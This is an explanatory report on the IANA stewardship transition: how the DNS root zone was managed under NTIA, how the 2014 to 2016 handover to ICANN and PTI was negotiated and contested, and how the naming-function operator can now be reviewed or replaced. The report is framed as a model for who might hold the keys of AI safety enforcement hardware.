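# The IANA stewardship transition as a model for controlling the root of trust in AI safety hardware

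## The DNS root and who controlled it before 2014

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns internet names such as www.ntia.doc.gov into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another. Its top level is a small file called the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (such as .com, .org and .uk) and the servers responsible for each. Until 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had to authorise every change to that file. NTIA also held the contract under which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, kept the file's records. In the IANA stewardship transition, announced in March 2014 and completed in October 2016, the US government gave up both powers, and accountability mechanisms inside ICANN replaced them. IANA stands for Internet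 Assigned Numbers Authority, an old name for the record-keeping work.

The comparison with AI comes from a proposal for enforcement hardware, in which AI chips or modules attached to them would run only workloads that satisfy signed or proved safety rules. Somebody would have to hold the keys behind those rules. Like the DNS, this hardware would have a small technical root, and whoever held it could affect everyone who relies on it.

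### Looking up a name

When someone types example.org into a browser, the browser passes the query to a recursive resolver, a server (often the internet provider's) that does the searching. A resolver that has just started has only the "root hints", a short list of root server addresses configured in advance. It queries one of them. The root server doesn't have the address for example.org, but it returns the names and addresses of the servers for .org. The resolver queries one of those to find which servers answer for example.org, then queries one of them for the address. It keeps these answers for a while, so most later lookups skip the first steps.

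The root zone is short. For each top-level domain, it lists the name servers, their addresses where necessary, and a record used for checking signatures. It also lists the root servers. *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014), by ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), is the fullest account of the old arrangements. It points out that root zone management does not extend to names further down, such as example.org. Whoever controls the root can therefore act only on whole top-level domains. They can delete .org or point it at different servers, and either change affects every name under .org.

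The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) gives the standard explanation of why everyone must use the same root. With several public roots, customers of different internet providers could click the same link and arrive at different places. A DNS client assumes that the first records it finds are valid, and the protocol gives it no way to discover that another authority has published conflicting ones. Private networks may keep private names, but a name meant for the whole internet has to come from one hierarchy.

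In the same document, the Internet Architecture Board noted that a resolver gets the root servers' addresses from its configuration, outside the DNS, and that these addresses never expire. At many sites they were years out of date. In effect, the Board wrote, every full-service resolver in the world delegates the root to the root servers "of its choice". No technical barrier stops an operator from choosing others. The system holds together because an operator who leaves alone loses the common namespace that made the root worth using. This dependence also makes a bad root hard to escape, since a resolver that receives conflicting answers cannot tell which servers are the real ones.

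### The three IANA functions

The record-keeping began with Jon Postel. In May 1972, as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, he proposed "a czar (me?)" to hand out the numbers that standard network protocols needed. Postel did this for decades, largely as an unwritten part of research projects that the US Defense Department funded. ICANN, founded in 1998, took over the staff and resources from the University of Southern California, where Postel had moved. In February 2000, NTIA gave ICANN the first stand-alone contract for the work, at no cost to the government.

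The IANA operator has three main functions. The first is to process changes to the root zone file and to a companion database of contact details for each top-level domain. The second is to allocate internet numbers, chiefly blocks of addresses, to five Regional Internet Registries, which pass them on to networks in their regions. The third is to maintain the protocol parameter registries, which list the codes that let independently written programs interpret a given value the same way. The operator also looks after two special top-level domains, .arpa and .int. By SSAC's count, the staff processed 2,695 protocol parameter transactions between September 2013 and April 2014, compared with 485 for the root zone and three for numbers.

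All three functions involve carrying out policy, which is separate from making it. Policy determines, for example, which new top-level domains may exist and who qualifies to run them. The operator checks each request against the policy and makes the entry. For protocol parameters, the policy comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes internet standards. For numbers, it comes from the five regional registries, which must all agree on a global policy before it goes to ICANN for ratification. The two jobs overlapped at ICANN for names, because ICANN develops the policy and also housed the staff who carried it out. The 2012 contract tried to keep the jobs apart by barring the IANA staff from policy development, but SSAC reported that people still disagreed about whether both belonged in one organisation.

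Country domains such as .fr complicate the picture further. 

Country-code domains use two-letter codes from an international standard, ISO 3166. IANA (2006) described the choice of who runs each domain as a decision for the local internet community. IANA staff had to verify that a transfer to a new manager had local support. When a government demanded a transfer and local participants objected, the staff traditionally waited for consensus, which could take years.

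### One change through the old chain

NTIA (2014) illustrated its role in the process with an imaginary top-level domain, .ntia, whose manager wants to remove the name server NS2.NTIA and add NS4.NTIA. Such a change involved five parties.

The manager submits the request to ICANN through an online system. ICANN's staff confirm that the domain's administrative and technical contacts both agree and test whether the new server meets the technical requirements. ICANN then notifies NTIA over a secure channel and sends a copy of the request to Verisign, the company that runs .com and maintained the root zone file under a separate agreement with NTIA.

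NTIA checked only that the notice had arrived securely and that it included the standard information, ICANN's certification that it had followed its own procedures, and a request for authorisation. If so, NTIA authorised Verisign to go ahead. Verisign ran its own technical checks, edited and signed the file, and placed it on distribution servers, which it updated twice a day. The thirteen root servers, lettered A to M, collected the new file from there and published it. Verisign reported completion to ICANN and NTIA, and ICANN told the manager.

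In the period SSAC examined, the median change request took five days from start to finish, and the slowest took 39. NTIA accounted for little of that time because it answered every request within 24 hours. In November 2014, it received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change contact details, and 22 to create a top-level domain or transfer one to a new manager.

The legal agreements were structured differently from the flow of data. ICANN had a contract with NTIA and Verisign had a cooperative agreement with it, but ICANN and Verisign had no agreement with each other on root zone management. The root server operators were independent organisations. Except for Verisign's operation of the A server, they provided the service without any formal agreement or service commitment, although a few had exchanged letters or memoranda of understanding with ICANN.

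### Signing keys, trust anchors and the root of trust

Verisign signed the file as part of DNSSEC, the DNS Security Extensions. The original DNS protocol let an attacker alter an answer on its way to the resolver. DNSSEC fixes this flaw with pairs of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key, called the signing key, uses it to sign data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the data came from that holder and has not been altered since.

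The check is reliable only if the resolver has the right public key. The signed root zone identifies the key for .org, and the signed records of .org identify the key for example.org. The first key in this chain is a trust anchor, a public key stored in a device or program as the starting point for checking signatures. The root of trust is the key or component that a system trusts without further proof and from which its other trust derives. In DNSSEC, the root of trust is the root zone's key signing key, or root key, which ICANN generated in 2010. Every resolver that validates signatures uses the public half of this key as its trust anchor.

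ICANN used the root key to sign a second key, the zone signing key, which Verisign used to sign the root zone file. This arrangement let Verisign replace its own key often without every resolver needing a new trust anchor. NTIA authorised Verisign's use of each batch of keys that ICANN had signed.

None of this cryptographically enforced NTIA's authorisation of individual changes. Verisign had the file and a valid zone signing key, so it could have signed and distributed a change that NTIA had never seen, and resolvers would have accepted it. The safeguards were Verisign's agreement with the government and the public availability of the root zone, which meant others could notice such a change. A signature can be used to check who signed a file and that it is intact, but institutions have to check whether the signer followed the proper procedure.

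### What NTIA held and what it lacked

NTIA's formal power came from the contract. The version that took effect in October 2012 ran for three years, with two optional two-year extensions. ICANN's *Overview of IANA Functions Contract* sets out the terms. NTIA could inspect reports before publication, hold monthly reviews and visit the site each year. ICANN needed the government's consent to replace key personnel. It also had to hire an external auditor, keep contingency plans and prepare for a handover to a successor. ICANN could not itself change the root zone, or alter the policies and procedures for the work on its own authority.

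Outside the contract, the US government had very little control over the DNS. Congress had never made NTIA or any other agency responsible for it, and NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) states that the agency never had legal authority to regulate ICANN. NTIA had no role in managing numbers or protocol parameters. In ICANN's policy debates, the United States was one member of an advisory committee of governments. NTIA described its role in root zone changes as clerical and "judgment free with regards to content".

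That description fits what NTIA did better than what it had the power to do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 briefing for Congress, notes that NTIA had the authority to refuse a change but never did. In a comment on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014), Karl Auerbach argued that nothing bound NTIA to its own procedure and that it could have bypassed ICANN and sent instructions directly to Verisign. Other governments had reason to care about this power however NTIA had behaved, because many of them regarded their country domains as national resources and a foreign agency had to approve every change to those entries.

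The best example of NTIA using its leverage involved the IANA contract rather than the root zone file. With the previous contract close to expiry, NTIA consulted the public twice in 2011 on how to improve the work, and in November it invited bids for a new contract with added requirements. These included a structural separation of policymaking from implementation, a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy, more respect for the laws of individual countries, and more consultation and reporting. On 10 March 2012 NTIA cancelled the tender because, according to its *Notice*, it had received no proposals that met "the requirements requested by the global community". Intellectual Property Watch's *US Government Scuttles Plan To Share Control Of The Internet* (2012) called the decision a setback to ICANN's expectations of winning the contract.

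NTIA extended the old contract by six months, to the end of September, and reissued the tender in April. In July it awarded ICANN the new contract, which included the added requirements (NTIA, *Commerce Department Awards Contract for Management of Key Internet Functions to ICANN*, 2012). The threat of losing the work was real enough to bring a bid that met the terms. But a sanction of this kind works best as a threat, because the service could not stop while NTIA looked for another operator, and ICANN, the incumbent, kept performing the functions throughout.

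### Accountability in the old arrangement

Accountability has four parts: who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what sanction if the answer is not good enough. ICANN answered to NTIA for how it performed the IANA functions, and could lose the contract if NTIA was not satisfied. Verisign answered to NTIA for maintaining the root zone file, under its cooperative agreement. Most root server operators were not formally accountable to anyone, and the only check on them was that resolver operators could slowly stop using their servers.

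ICANN's accountability for its policy decisions was much looser. Under the Affirmation of Commitments, a voluntary 2009 agreement with NTIA, review teams drawn from governments, industry, civil society and technical bodies periodically assessed its performance. ICANN adopted some of their recommendations, but either side could withdraw from the agreement. In practice, the IANA contract also helped hold ICANN accountable. The Congressional Research Service described it as a "backstop" that reassured internet users that the US government could step in if ICANN became insolvent, failed in its duties or fell under the control of one interest. No clause gave NTIA a general power to correct ICANN's policies, so the reassurance came from ICANN's need to keep the contract.

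NTIA answered to the President and Congress. Managers of country domains outside the United States had no comparable power over NTIA, even though it had to approve every change to their domains' entries in the root zone.

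## How the transfer was negotiated, 2014 to 2016

### A temporary role that lasted

The US government had planned from the beginning to give up control of the root. In July 1997, President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS. The following year, the department said it would hand coordination to a new nonprofit formed by private internet interests, which became ICANN. Milton Mueller (2015), a Georgia Tech professor and longtime participant in disputes over DNS governance, writes that the plan gave NTIA only two more years of control.

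NTIA stayed for eighteen years, largely because few people trusted ICANN. At first the government also wanted a counterweight to Network Solutions, which then had a monopoly on registering names in generic domains such as .com. ICANN's own conduct added to the doubts. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (2025), Mueller recalls that the Commerce Department asked ICANN to create a membership that would help elect its Board. ICANN delayed, then held an election, and voters chose several critics, including Karl Auerbach. The other directors kept the critics out of decisions, and ICANN later used its power to abolish the elections.

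At the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations process that ran from 2002 to 2005, many other governments attacked both ICANN and the US role in it. American officials were warning against government control of the internet while their own government approved every change to the root. Mueller thought foreigners could reasonably ask why every government shouldn't have a say. ICANN's Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) argued in 2014 that giving one government exclusive powers had encouraged tendencies towards a fragmented internet.

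The pressure grew in late 2012, when governments used this contradiction against the United States at a conference of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In Mueller's account, the conference helped convince the Obama administration that it should finally give up control of ICANN. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. US control of ICANN played no part in that surveillance, but Mueller thought it "not entirely unfair" for people to link the two politically.

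On 7 October 2013, the heads of ten technical organisations issued the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation*. The signatories included the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and all five regional registries. They expressed "strong concern" about the surveillance and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive, also signed, although ICANN was NTIA's contractor.

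### NTIA's conditions

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to transfer its role to "the global multistakeholder community". The announcement made no mention of surveillance. NTIA gave as its reasons that ICANN had matured and that international support for multistakeholder governance was growing. It asked ICANN to convene the people affected and produce a plan. The plan needed broad community support and had to satisfy four principles, which NTIA later explained in more detail:

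- **Support and enhance the multistakeholder model.** NTIA wanted an open drafting process with international support, and safeguards to ensure that changes to the registries followed the agreed policies.
- **Maintain the security, stability and resilience of the DNS.** Authority had to remain spread among several organisations, to avoid a single point of failure or capture.
- **Meet the needs and expectations of IANA's customers.** This meant clear service levels, audits and a continued separation of policymaking from operations.
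- **Maintain the openness of the internet.** The operator had to go on administering the root neutrally, so that nobody could use it to interfere with free expression.

NTIA also ruled out in advance any plan that would replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. It based this decision on resolutions supporting multistakeholder governance that both houses of Congress had passed unanimously in 2012.

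NTIA did not name a successor. The term "global multistakeholder community" covered many people and organisations, which could not sign a contract or go to court as a group. Participants spent much of the next two years deciding who would act for the community.

### The dispute over ICANN's part in the process

ICANN had a large stake in the plan it was convening others to write. On 8 April 2014, it published a draft process and a document on scope, in which it said that its role as operator "is not the focus of the transition". Mueller attacked this in *ICANN anything that doesn't give IANA to me is out of scope* (2014), a post for the Internet Governance Project, the policy group he runs. He argued that if nobody could discuss a different operator, the only possible outcome was for ICANN to keep the role.

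In March, Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis, a researcher at Syracuse University, had proposed a rival plan to move root zone operations to a new body made up of domain registries and root server operators. A contract would require the body to follow ICANN's policies. Syracuse University's *Plan to End U.S. Control of ICANN Submitted to Brazil Meeting* (2014) quotes Kuerbis's argument that the registries and operators depended directly on the root and so had strong incentives to keep it stable.

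Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the European Commission, also objected to ICANN's limits. She said that ways of separating policy, operations and oversight should not be "off-limits". ICANN staff responded that the Commerce Department had approved the document on scope, but the department never confirmed this. The working group on names still spent months on the question that ICANN had tried to exclude.

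### Why accountability became a condition

Participants also wanted something to replace the leverage of periodic contract renewals. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) explained that these renewals had helped hold ICANN to its promises.

In June 2014, the entire Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that develops policy for generic domains, called on the Board to support an independent accountability mechanism. The GNSO includes domain name sellers, trademark owners and civil society groups, who often disagree. In *GNSO Joint Statement on ICANN Accountability and IANA Transition* (2014), Keith Drazek of Verisign called a consensus statement from all of them unprecedented.

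People at ICANN's meetings argued over how tightly to link the reforms to the transfer. An email from that month, *Proposed Joint Statement on IANA Transition and ICANN Accountability*, records a remark that the two processes were "interdependent". It also records a later warning, from a meeting between the Board and government representatives, that they should be only "interrelated" because some people wanted to delay the transition. The wording mattered because if the processes were merely related, the US government could leave before ICANN had changed anything.

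According to CircleID (2014), Verisign took the stricter view, supporting the transfer only if NTIA first accepted the accountability reforms and ICANN had put enough of them into practice. CircleID's *Constituencies Coalesce on IANA Transition and Enhanced ICANN Accountability Principles* (2014) reported that NTIA's head, Lawrence Strickling, made the link between the transfer and accountability reform official in a speech on 22 July. He later told the Senate that both issues had to be settled "before any transition takes place".

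Mueller called accountability the "quid pro quo" for the transfer. ICANN wanted its independence, and the other participants could withhold the broad support that NTIA required. They would lose that leverage once the contract ended, so the accountability reforms had to come first. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which announces Mueller's history of the transition, describes a community that "struggled with ICANN management and lawyers" over how to make ICANN answerable without the US government. The book attributes part of the long delay in ending US control to ICANN's early instability and weak accountability.

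### Three proposals for the IANA functions

The work ran on two tracks, one for the IANA functions and one for ICANN's accountability. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group (ICG), whose 30 members represented 13 communities, managed the first. It left the drafting to the three communities that used the functions, since they already made the policies and dealt with the operator. In September 2014, it asked each of the three for a proposal by 15 January 2015.

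| Function | Drafting group | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Cross Community Working Group (CWG-Stewardship) | A new ICANN affiliate, PTI, does the work under contract with ICANN |
| Numbers | Consolidated RIR IANA Stewardship Proposal (CRISP) Team | ICANN does the work under a service contract with the five regional registries |
| Protocol parameters | IANAPLAN working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force | ICANN continues under its existing memorandum with the engineers |

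The numbers and protocol groups finished their proposals in January 2015. Both represented organisations outside ICANN that already had working agreements with it, so those organisations could take over NTIA's role. The numbers community added a committee, with members from each region, to review the operator's performance. The protocol engineers mainly wanted ICANN to acknowledge that their registries were in the public domain and that it would cooperate if they moved the work elsewhere.

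The proposal for names took longer. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that ICANN performed the naming function itself, and no outside customer organisation was ready to take over NTIA's role. The names group, which had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, missed the January deadline. It had to choose between creating an external organisation to oversee the work and making ICANN more accountable. Its final proposal drew on both ideas, with ICANN replacing NTIA as overseer and a legally separate affiliate becoming the operator.

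ICANN therefore kept the work, as it had wanted in April 2014. But each community gained a way to replace the operator, an option the original scoping document would have made hard even to discuss. The names community made its proposal expressly conditional on the accountability reforms, so neither track could succeed alone.

### The accountability track

A second cross-community group, CCWG-Accountability, wrote the reforms to ICANN itself. ICANN's constituent bodies appointed 28 members, and another 172 people joined as individual participants. Anyone could attend and speak, but only the appointed members took part in consensus decisions.

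The group divided its work by urgency. Work Stream 1 covered whatever ICANN had to adopt or commit to before the contract expired. Work Stream 2 covered questions that could wait, including the law ICANN operated under and its approach to human rights. The most important result of Work Stream 1 was a set of powers, enforceable in California courts, that would let ICANN's community overrule or remove its Board.

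To check their design, the members listed 37 possible crises and asked whether ICANN's old and proposed rules could handle each one. These "stress tests" included bankruptcy, a failure to process root zone changes, hostile legislation and the capture of ICANN by one group of stakeholders. The members also asked whether anyone could use the new procedures to paralyse ICANN. Where the existing rules failed, they proposed a remedy. They had to be specific about what they feared, though they could test the rules only on paper.

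ICANN's Board sent the combined plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016. By NTIA's count, participants in both tracks had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it, about thirteen years of full-time work for one person, and had exchanged over 33,000 emails and held over 600 meetings and calls. NTIA called this the largest multistakeholder process ever undertaken. These figures are better evidence of effort than of broad participation, since a small number of committed people can produce many emails. Mueller acknowledged to Hendrix that participation takes time and money, so specialists and businesses with a financial interest end up doing most of it.

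### How NTIA tested the plan

For the first of its three assessments of the plan, NTIA worked with other agencies, including the Defense, Justice and State departments, to turn its 2014 criteria into detailed questions. Reviewers answered the questions for each of the three functional proposals and for the accountability reforms, citing evidence for every answer.

The second test came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO reported in 2015 that NTIA had no formal framework for judging the plan. On GAO's advice, NTIA adopted parts of the internal-control principles of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which auditors use to judge whether an organisation can manage its risks. NTIA examined the organisational environment, risk assessment and monitoring. It marked several questions about PTI "yellow" because details,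 such as the ethical standards expected of PTI's directors, did not yet exist.

For the third test, NTIA (2016) hired outside governance experts: the law professors John Coffee of Columbia and Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn, and Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. They found that the accountability plan favoured consensus and dialogue over speed, which they thought suited ICANN, though it might not suit a profit-making company. They judged the chance of a takeover by governments or commercial interests to be "extremely remote".

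On 9 June 2016, NTIA announced that the plan had met its criteria. Some of its findings followed almost directly from how the plan was written. For example, NTIA's main reason for concluding that the proposals met customers' needs was that customers had written and approved them. The evidence on stability was better, because the same staff would continue the technical work under the same procedures. Nobody could yet know how the new powers would work in a dispute.

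### Opposition in Congress

Republicans in Congress began trying to slow the transfer within two weeks of the announcement. In March 2014, Representative John Shimkus introduced the DOTCOM Act, which would have made NTIA wait for a GAO study that had to include a definition of "multistakeholder model". A later, bipartisan version passed the House 378 to 25 in June 2015. It would have required NTIA to certify that the plan met its criteria and then wait 30 legislative days. The Senate's version was still in committee in September 2016.

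Congress passed spending laws that barred NTIA from using its funds to give up its stewardship role during fiscal years 2015 and 2016. In August 2015, with the transition plan unfinished, NTIA extended the IANA contract by a year to 30 September 2016, the same day the fiscal 2016 ban ended.

On 8 June 2016, the day before NTIA approved the plan, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act. It would have blocked the transfer, with no expiry date, unless Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. The bill would also have required NTIA to certify that the US government had secured sole ownership of .gov and .mil, and a contract giving it exclusive use of them forever.

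Cruz and other critics feared that governments hostile to free speech would gain influence once NTIA left. They saw the US role as a last defence and thought the Snowden disclosures had strengthened foreign demands for control. Supporters replied that the US role encouraged those demands, because the United States could not convincingly tell other governments to stay out while it held special power over the root.

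Mueller also denied that NTIA had ever protected free speech. The Commerce Department had refused requests from digital rights advocates to put free-expression protections into its arrangements with ICANN. He thought the real risk came instead from ICANN's own Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). In 2013, the GAC demanded extra regulation for more than 200 new domains, including .health and .games, after companies had applied for them under published rules. ICANN's Board spent eleven months working out how to accommodate the demand. The United States, Australia, Brazil and the European Commission were among those pressing for such rules.

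The final plan limited the influence Mueller described but did not remove it. The GAC's advice received special weight only when no member government formally objected, so a majority of states could not outvote the rest. The Board could still reject such advice by a 60 per cent vote, and government officials remained barred from serving as voting directors. But advice adopted without objection carried more weight than that of any other ICANN body.

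Capture by industry was discussed less publicly. The plan's main protection was to require several ICANN bodies to agree before the community could use its strongest powers. This makes a formal takeover difficult, as the governance experts concluded. It does less to address the imbalance Mueller described, in which the companies with the most at stake can afford to attend the most meetings.

Other sceptics accepted the transfer but wanted a trial period, with NTIA keeping the contract until ICANN's new structure had been shown to work and Work Stream 2 was complete. They argued mainly that the government could not reverse the transfer afterwards. Supporters replied that a delay would make the United States look insincere and help governments that wanted to move the DNS to the United Nations. This was a serious argument against waiting, but it did not answer the point about reversibility.

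In September 2016, Cruz and his allies tried one last time to block the transfer through a government funding bill. They failed, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed that month did not renew the ban.

### The states' lawsuit

On 28 September, two days before the contract expired, the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transfer. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016), the states argued that the root zone was government property, which only Congress could give away under the Constitution. They cited a clause in the IANA contract that made the US government the owner of its deliverables, including the "automated root zone". They also objected on free-speech grounds. A speaker whose domain is missing from the root zone has almost no audience, so unrestricted control over the file would let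 ICANN, a private body, decide who could be heard.

The states' most concrete worry was .gov, which they used for their own websites. In June 2016, ICANN had agreed in an exchange of letters not to transfer .gov or .mil without NTIA's written approval. The states objected that the letters were not binding and that ICANN might delete .gov or charge more for it.

Government lawyers replied in NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) that the complaint was "full of 'coulds' and 'mays'". They argued that the root zone file was published factual data that nobody owned, like the listings in a telephone directory. They also argued that no law obliged NTIA to extend a contract it no longer wanted, and that the states were not parties to that contract. The lawyers called the contract "largely symbolic" but warned that a forced extension would damage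 US foreign policy and encourage authoritarian governments. The two claims are compatible, because foreign governments had objected to what the contract represented as well as to how NTIA used it.

Mozilla, the digital rights group Access Now and several industry associations supported the government in the Internet Society's *IANA Amicus Brief* (2016). They noted that Congress had held seven hearings on the transition and that the states had ignored two years of open meetings.

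Judge George Hanks Jr. denied the states' request on 30 September in a decision that Next TV's *Judge Rejects AG Attempt to Block IANA Transition* (2016) described as one sentence long. His fuller reasons appeared a few days later. According to *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (Murphy, 2016), Hanks found the predicted harms speculative and added that any past misconduct by ICANN had happened under the same oversight system that the states wanted to keep.

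The IANA contract expired at midnight. The states dropped their case on 14 October, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016), so the court never gave a final ruling on whether the root zone had been government property.

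## Who runs the root registry now, and how the operator could be replaced

The IANA team kept working after the government's contract expired, but now through a separate company, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which ICANN formed in August 2016. PTI took over the IANA functions that October. A domain manager who wants to change a root zone entry sends the request to PTI, which checks it and passes it to Verisign. Verisign still maintains the root zone file, now under a direct agreement with ICANN. No government agency has to authorise the change.

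### A contractor controlled by its customer

PTI is a California nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its only member is ICANN, which elects its directors. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require ICANN to remain the only member. The *Governance* page on IANA's own website describes a board that combines ICANN's appointees with people from the wider community. According to an article by BTW Media, three of the five directors are employees of ICANN or PTI, and ICANN's Nominating Committee picks the candidates for the other two seats.

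ICANN also pays for the work. The *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires ICANN to supply the staff, equipment, facilities and money that PTI needs. PTI cannot charge anyone for naming services without ICANN's written consent, and any fee must reflect PTI's actual costs.

PTI depends heavily on its parent, ICANN, but as a separate company it has its own accounts, audits and records, so outsiders can see what the IANA work costs and a successor would know what it was taking over. ICANN also can't quietly absorb PTI again. The Empowered Community, the association through which five ICANN bodies can overrule the Board on listed matters, must approve changes to PTI's articles of incorporation. It can also block a sale, merger or dissolution of PTI, and fourteen kinds of change to PTI's bylaws.

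The naming contract, in which ICANN is the customer and PTI is the contractor, protects the domain managers who depend on the service. PTI must treat them all alike, whether or not they pay ICANN or have a contract with it. PTI must also keep serving a registry that is in a contract dispute with ICANN, so ICANN cannot use root zone changes as leverage. PTI's staff may supply facts to a policy debate but may not publicly campaign for a policy.

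Domain managers cannot enforce these promises under the contract, because it gives rights only to ICANN and PTI. If PTI performed badly, ICANN would have to act against a company that it controls and funds. The bylaws oblige ICANN to enforce the contract, but that duty may not help much when ICANN is the cause of the problem. If ICANN cut PTI's budget and requests piled up, for example, PTI would have a good defence against a complaint from ICANN. PTI's duty to perform depends on ICANN providing the agreed resources, and the contract excuses a failure that the other party caused.

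The contract also renews automatically every five years, which on the terms signed in 2016 meant renewals in October 2021 and October 2026. ICANN can terminate it or decline to renew it only to carry out a recommendation that has passed through the community procedures in the bylaws, and it must give PTI twelve months' notice of non-renewal. NTIA's old contract, by contrast, lapsed unless the government chose to extend it.

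ICANN and PTI cannot freely rewrite the most important terms, such as those on renewal, audits, funding and enforcement. The councils of the GNSO and its counterpart for country domains, the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), can veto a change to these terms if a majority of each council votes against it.

### Separate agreements for numbers and protocols

The five Regional Internet Registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) have their own agreements with ICANN. The registries signed a service level agreement in June 2016, and the IETF's memorandum of understanding dates from March 2000, according to a draft agreement by ICANN (2016). ICANN and the IETF add a supplement to the memorandum each year to set the current service commitments. ICANN subcontracts the work under both agreements to PTI.

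The same company maintains all three sets of registries, but its customers are in different legal positions. If PTI made mistakes in allocating address blocks, the regional registries could enforce their own contract with ICANN. The manager of .fr or .org has no equivalent contract for root zone services. The names community had no organisation ready to sign one during the transition, so it created a system of committees and votes to serve some of the same purposes.

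### How customers monitor PTI

The naming contract sets a target for each kind of request. In the 2016 version, PTI must complete its own review of a routine root zone change within five days for 90 per cent of requests each month. The change should then appear in the root zone within 72 hours in 99 per cent of cases. PTI has up to 60 days to review the creation or transfer of a country domain, which involves checking the request against policy and writing a report. The target for accuracy is 100 per cent. PTI publishes its results monthly, along with a list of every change request and its status.

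A small group called the Customer Standing Committee monitors the results. Generic domain registries appoint two of its members, the ccNSO appoints two to represent country domain registries, and PTI sends a liaison. Other ICANN bodies, including the GAC, which represents governments, may also send liaisons. Members should have direct experience of the naming service, which helps them tell an isolated delay from a pattern.

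A dissatisfied customer can complain to PTI, then to its management, and then to ICANN's Ombudsman. If that fails, the customer can ask for mediation at ICANN's expense. After mediation, a complaint that qualifies can go to the Independent Review Process, an arbitration over whether ICANN has broken its own rules. The Customer Standing Committee may separately investigate whether the complaint points to a persistent or systemic problem. A registry can use this process to get a ruling about poor service, but not to dismiss PTI.

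### From a failed repair to a new operator

The committee cannot dismiss PTI either, and the bylaws expressly bar it from starting the review that could lead to a replacement. Under Articles 17 to 19 of ICANN's bylaws, a performance problem would have to go through these steps:

1. The Customer Standing Committee identifies the problem and asks PTI to fix it under a set of agreed remedial procedures.
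2. If the repair fails, the committee refers the matter to the ccNSO and the GNSO. They examine what happened and consult ICANN's other constituent bodies.
3. The two councils vote on whether to hold a special review. They need a supermajority of the ccNSO Council, which means two-thirds unless its own rules define the term differently, and a "GNSO Supermajority" as the bylaws define it. ICANN's Board has no vote at this point.
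4. A review team of twelve members, chosen by ICANN's constituent bodies, investigates. The team works by consensus but can decide by a majority of its members. It may recommend a working group on separation, the bylaws' term for moving the naming function away from PTI or reorganising the company.
5. Both councils must approve the working group by the same supermajorities. The public comments, and the Board then votes. If the Board approves, the Empowered Community can still reject the decision.
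6. The working group has thirteen voting members, who should be different people from those on the review team. It decides how to resolve the problem. If it wants to invite bids from other operators, the councils, the Board and the Empowered Community have the same say over that recommendation as they had over creating the group.
7. The group assesses the bids, which may include one from PTI, and recommends an operator. Its choice goes through the same approvals. ICANN must then sign a contract with the chosen operator on substantially the terms that the group recommended.

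This route requires each council to reach its supermajority at least four times. A periodic review, held about every five years, can also recommend separation, in which case no vote on a special review is needed. Even then, no single body can replace the operator on its own, and either council can stop the process by withholding its votes.

The Board can also refuse a separation proposal, though it needs a two-thirds vote to do so if both councils support the proposal. If it refuses, or does nothing for 45 days, ICANN holds a community forum, and the Board then has another 45 days to decide. The bylaws expressly allow it to uphold its refusal.

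The Empowered Community can veto a replacement that the Board has approved. If the Board refuses a replacement, the veto cannot reverse that decision, and the Community would have to turn to its other powers, such as removing directors.

The bylaws and the contract are meant to make a handover affordable and safe. ICANN must pay the cost of finding and moving to a new operator, and may not cover it by raising domain registries' fees. PTI must keep an up-to-date transition plan and provide staff and expertise to help a successor. It may not subcontract any of its work, so a successor would take over from one company rather than a chain of suppliers. But the plan does not ensure that a qualified competitor exists, and BTW Media notes that there is no live market of alternative root registry operators. NTIA had much the same problem in 2012, when its tender failed.

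### The second review and the 2026 amendments

The most recent evidence about PTI's performance comes from a periodic review that ICANN's Board called for in September 2023. The review team assembled the next month, with twelve members from across ICANN's constituent bodies and liaisons from the Customer Standing Committee, PTI, and ICANN's staff and Board. The regional registries' representatives and the Internet Architecture Board declined to send liaisons.

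The team first heard from the IANA staff and was briefed on the Customer Standing Committee's work. It then compared PTI's performance with the contract, examined the contract's wording in detail, and went through the subjects that the bylaws require a review to cover, such as service levels, transparency and systemic problems. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), the team's draft report from March 2025, concludes that PTI works reliably and efficiently. The team found "no areas of performance deficiency". It noted several apparent breaches of service targets, but delays in customers' own systems or processes had caused them. The Ombudsman had never received a complaint.

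The draft made four recommendations:

- ICANN should remove detailed DNSSEC policy from the contract, because the policy changes often and the contract could fall out of date.
- The contract should instead identify the authority responsible for DNSSEC policy. The team gave this high priority but could not itself work out who that authority was.
- ICANN should publish the contract in its amended form, or at least show which lines have changed.
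- The five-year interval between reviews should start when a review team delivers its final report, and not when the team first convenes.

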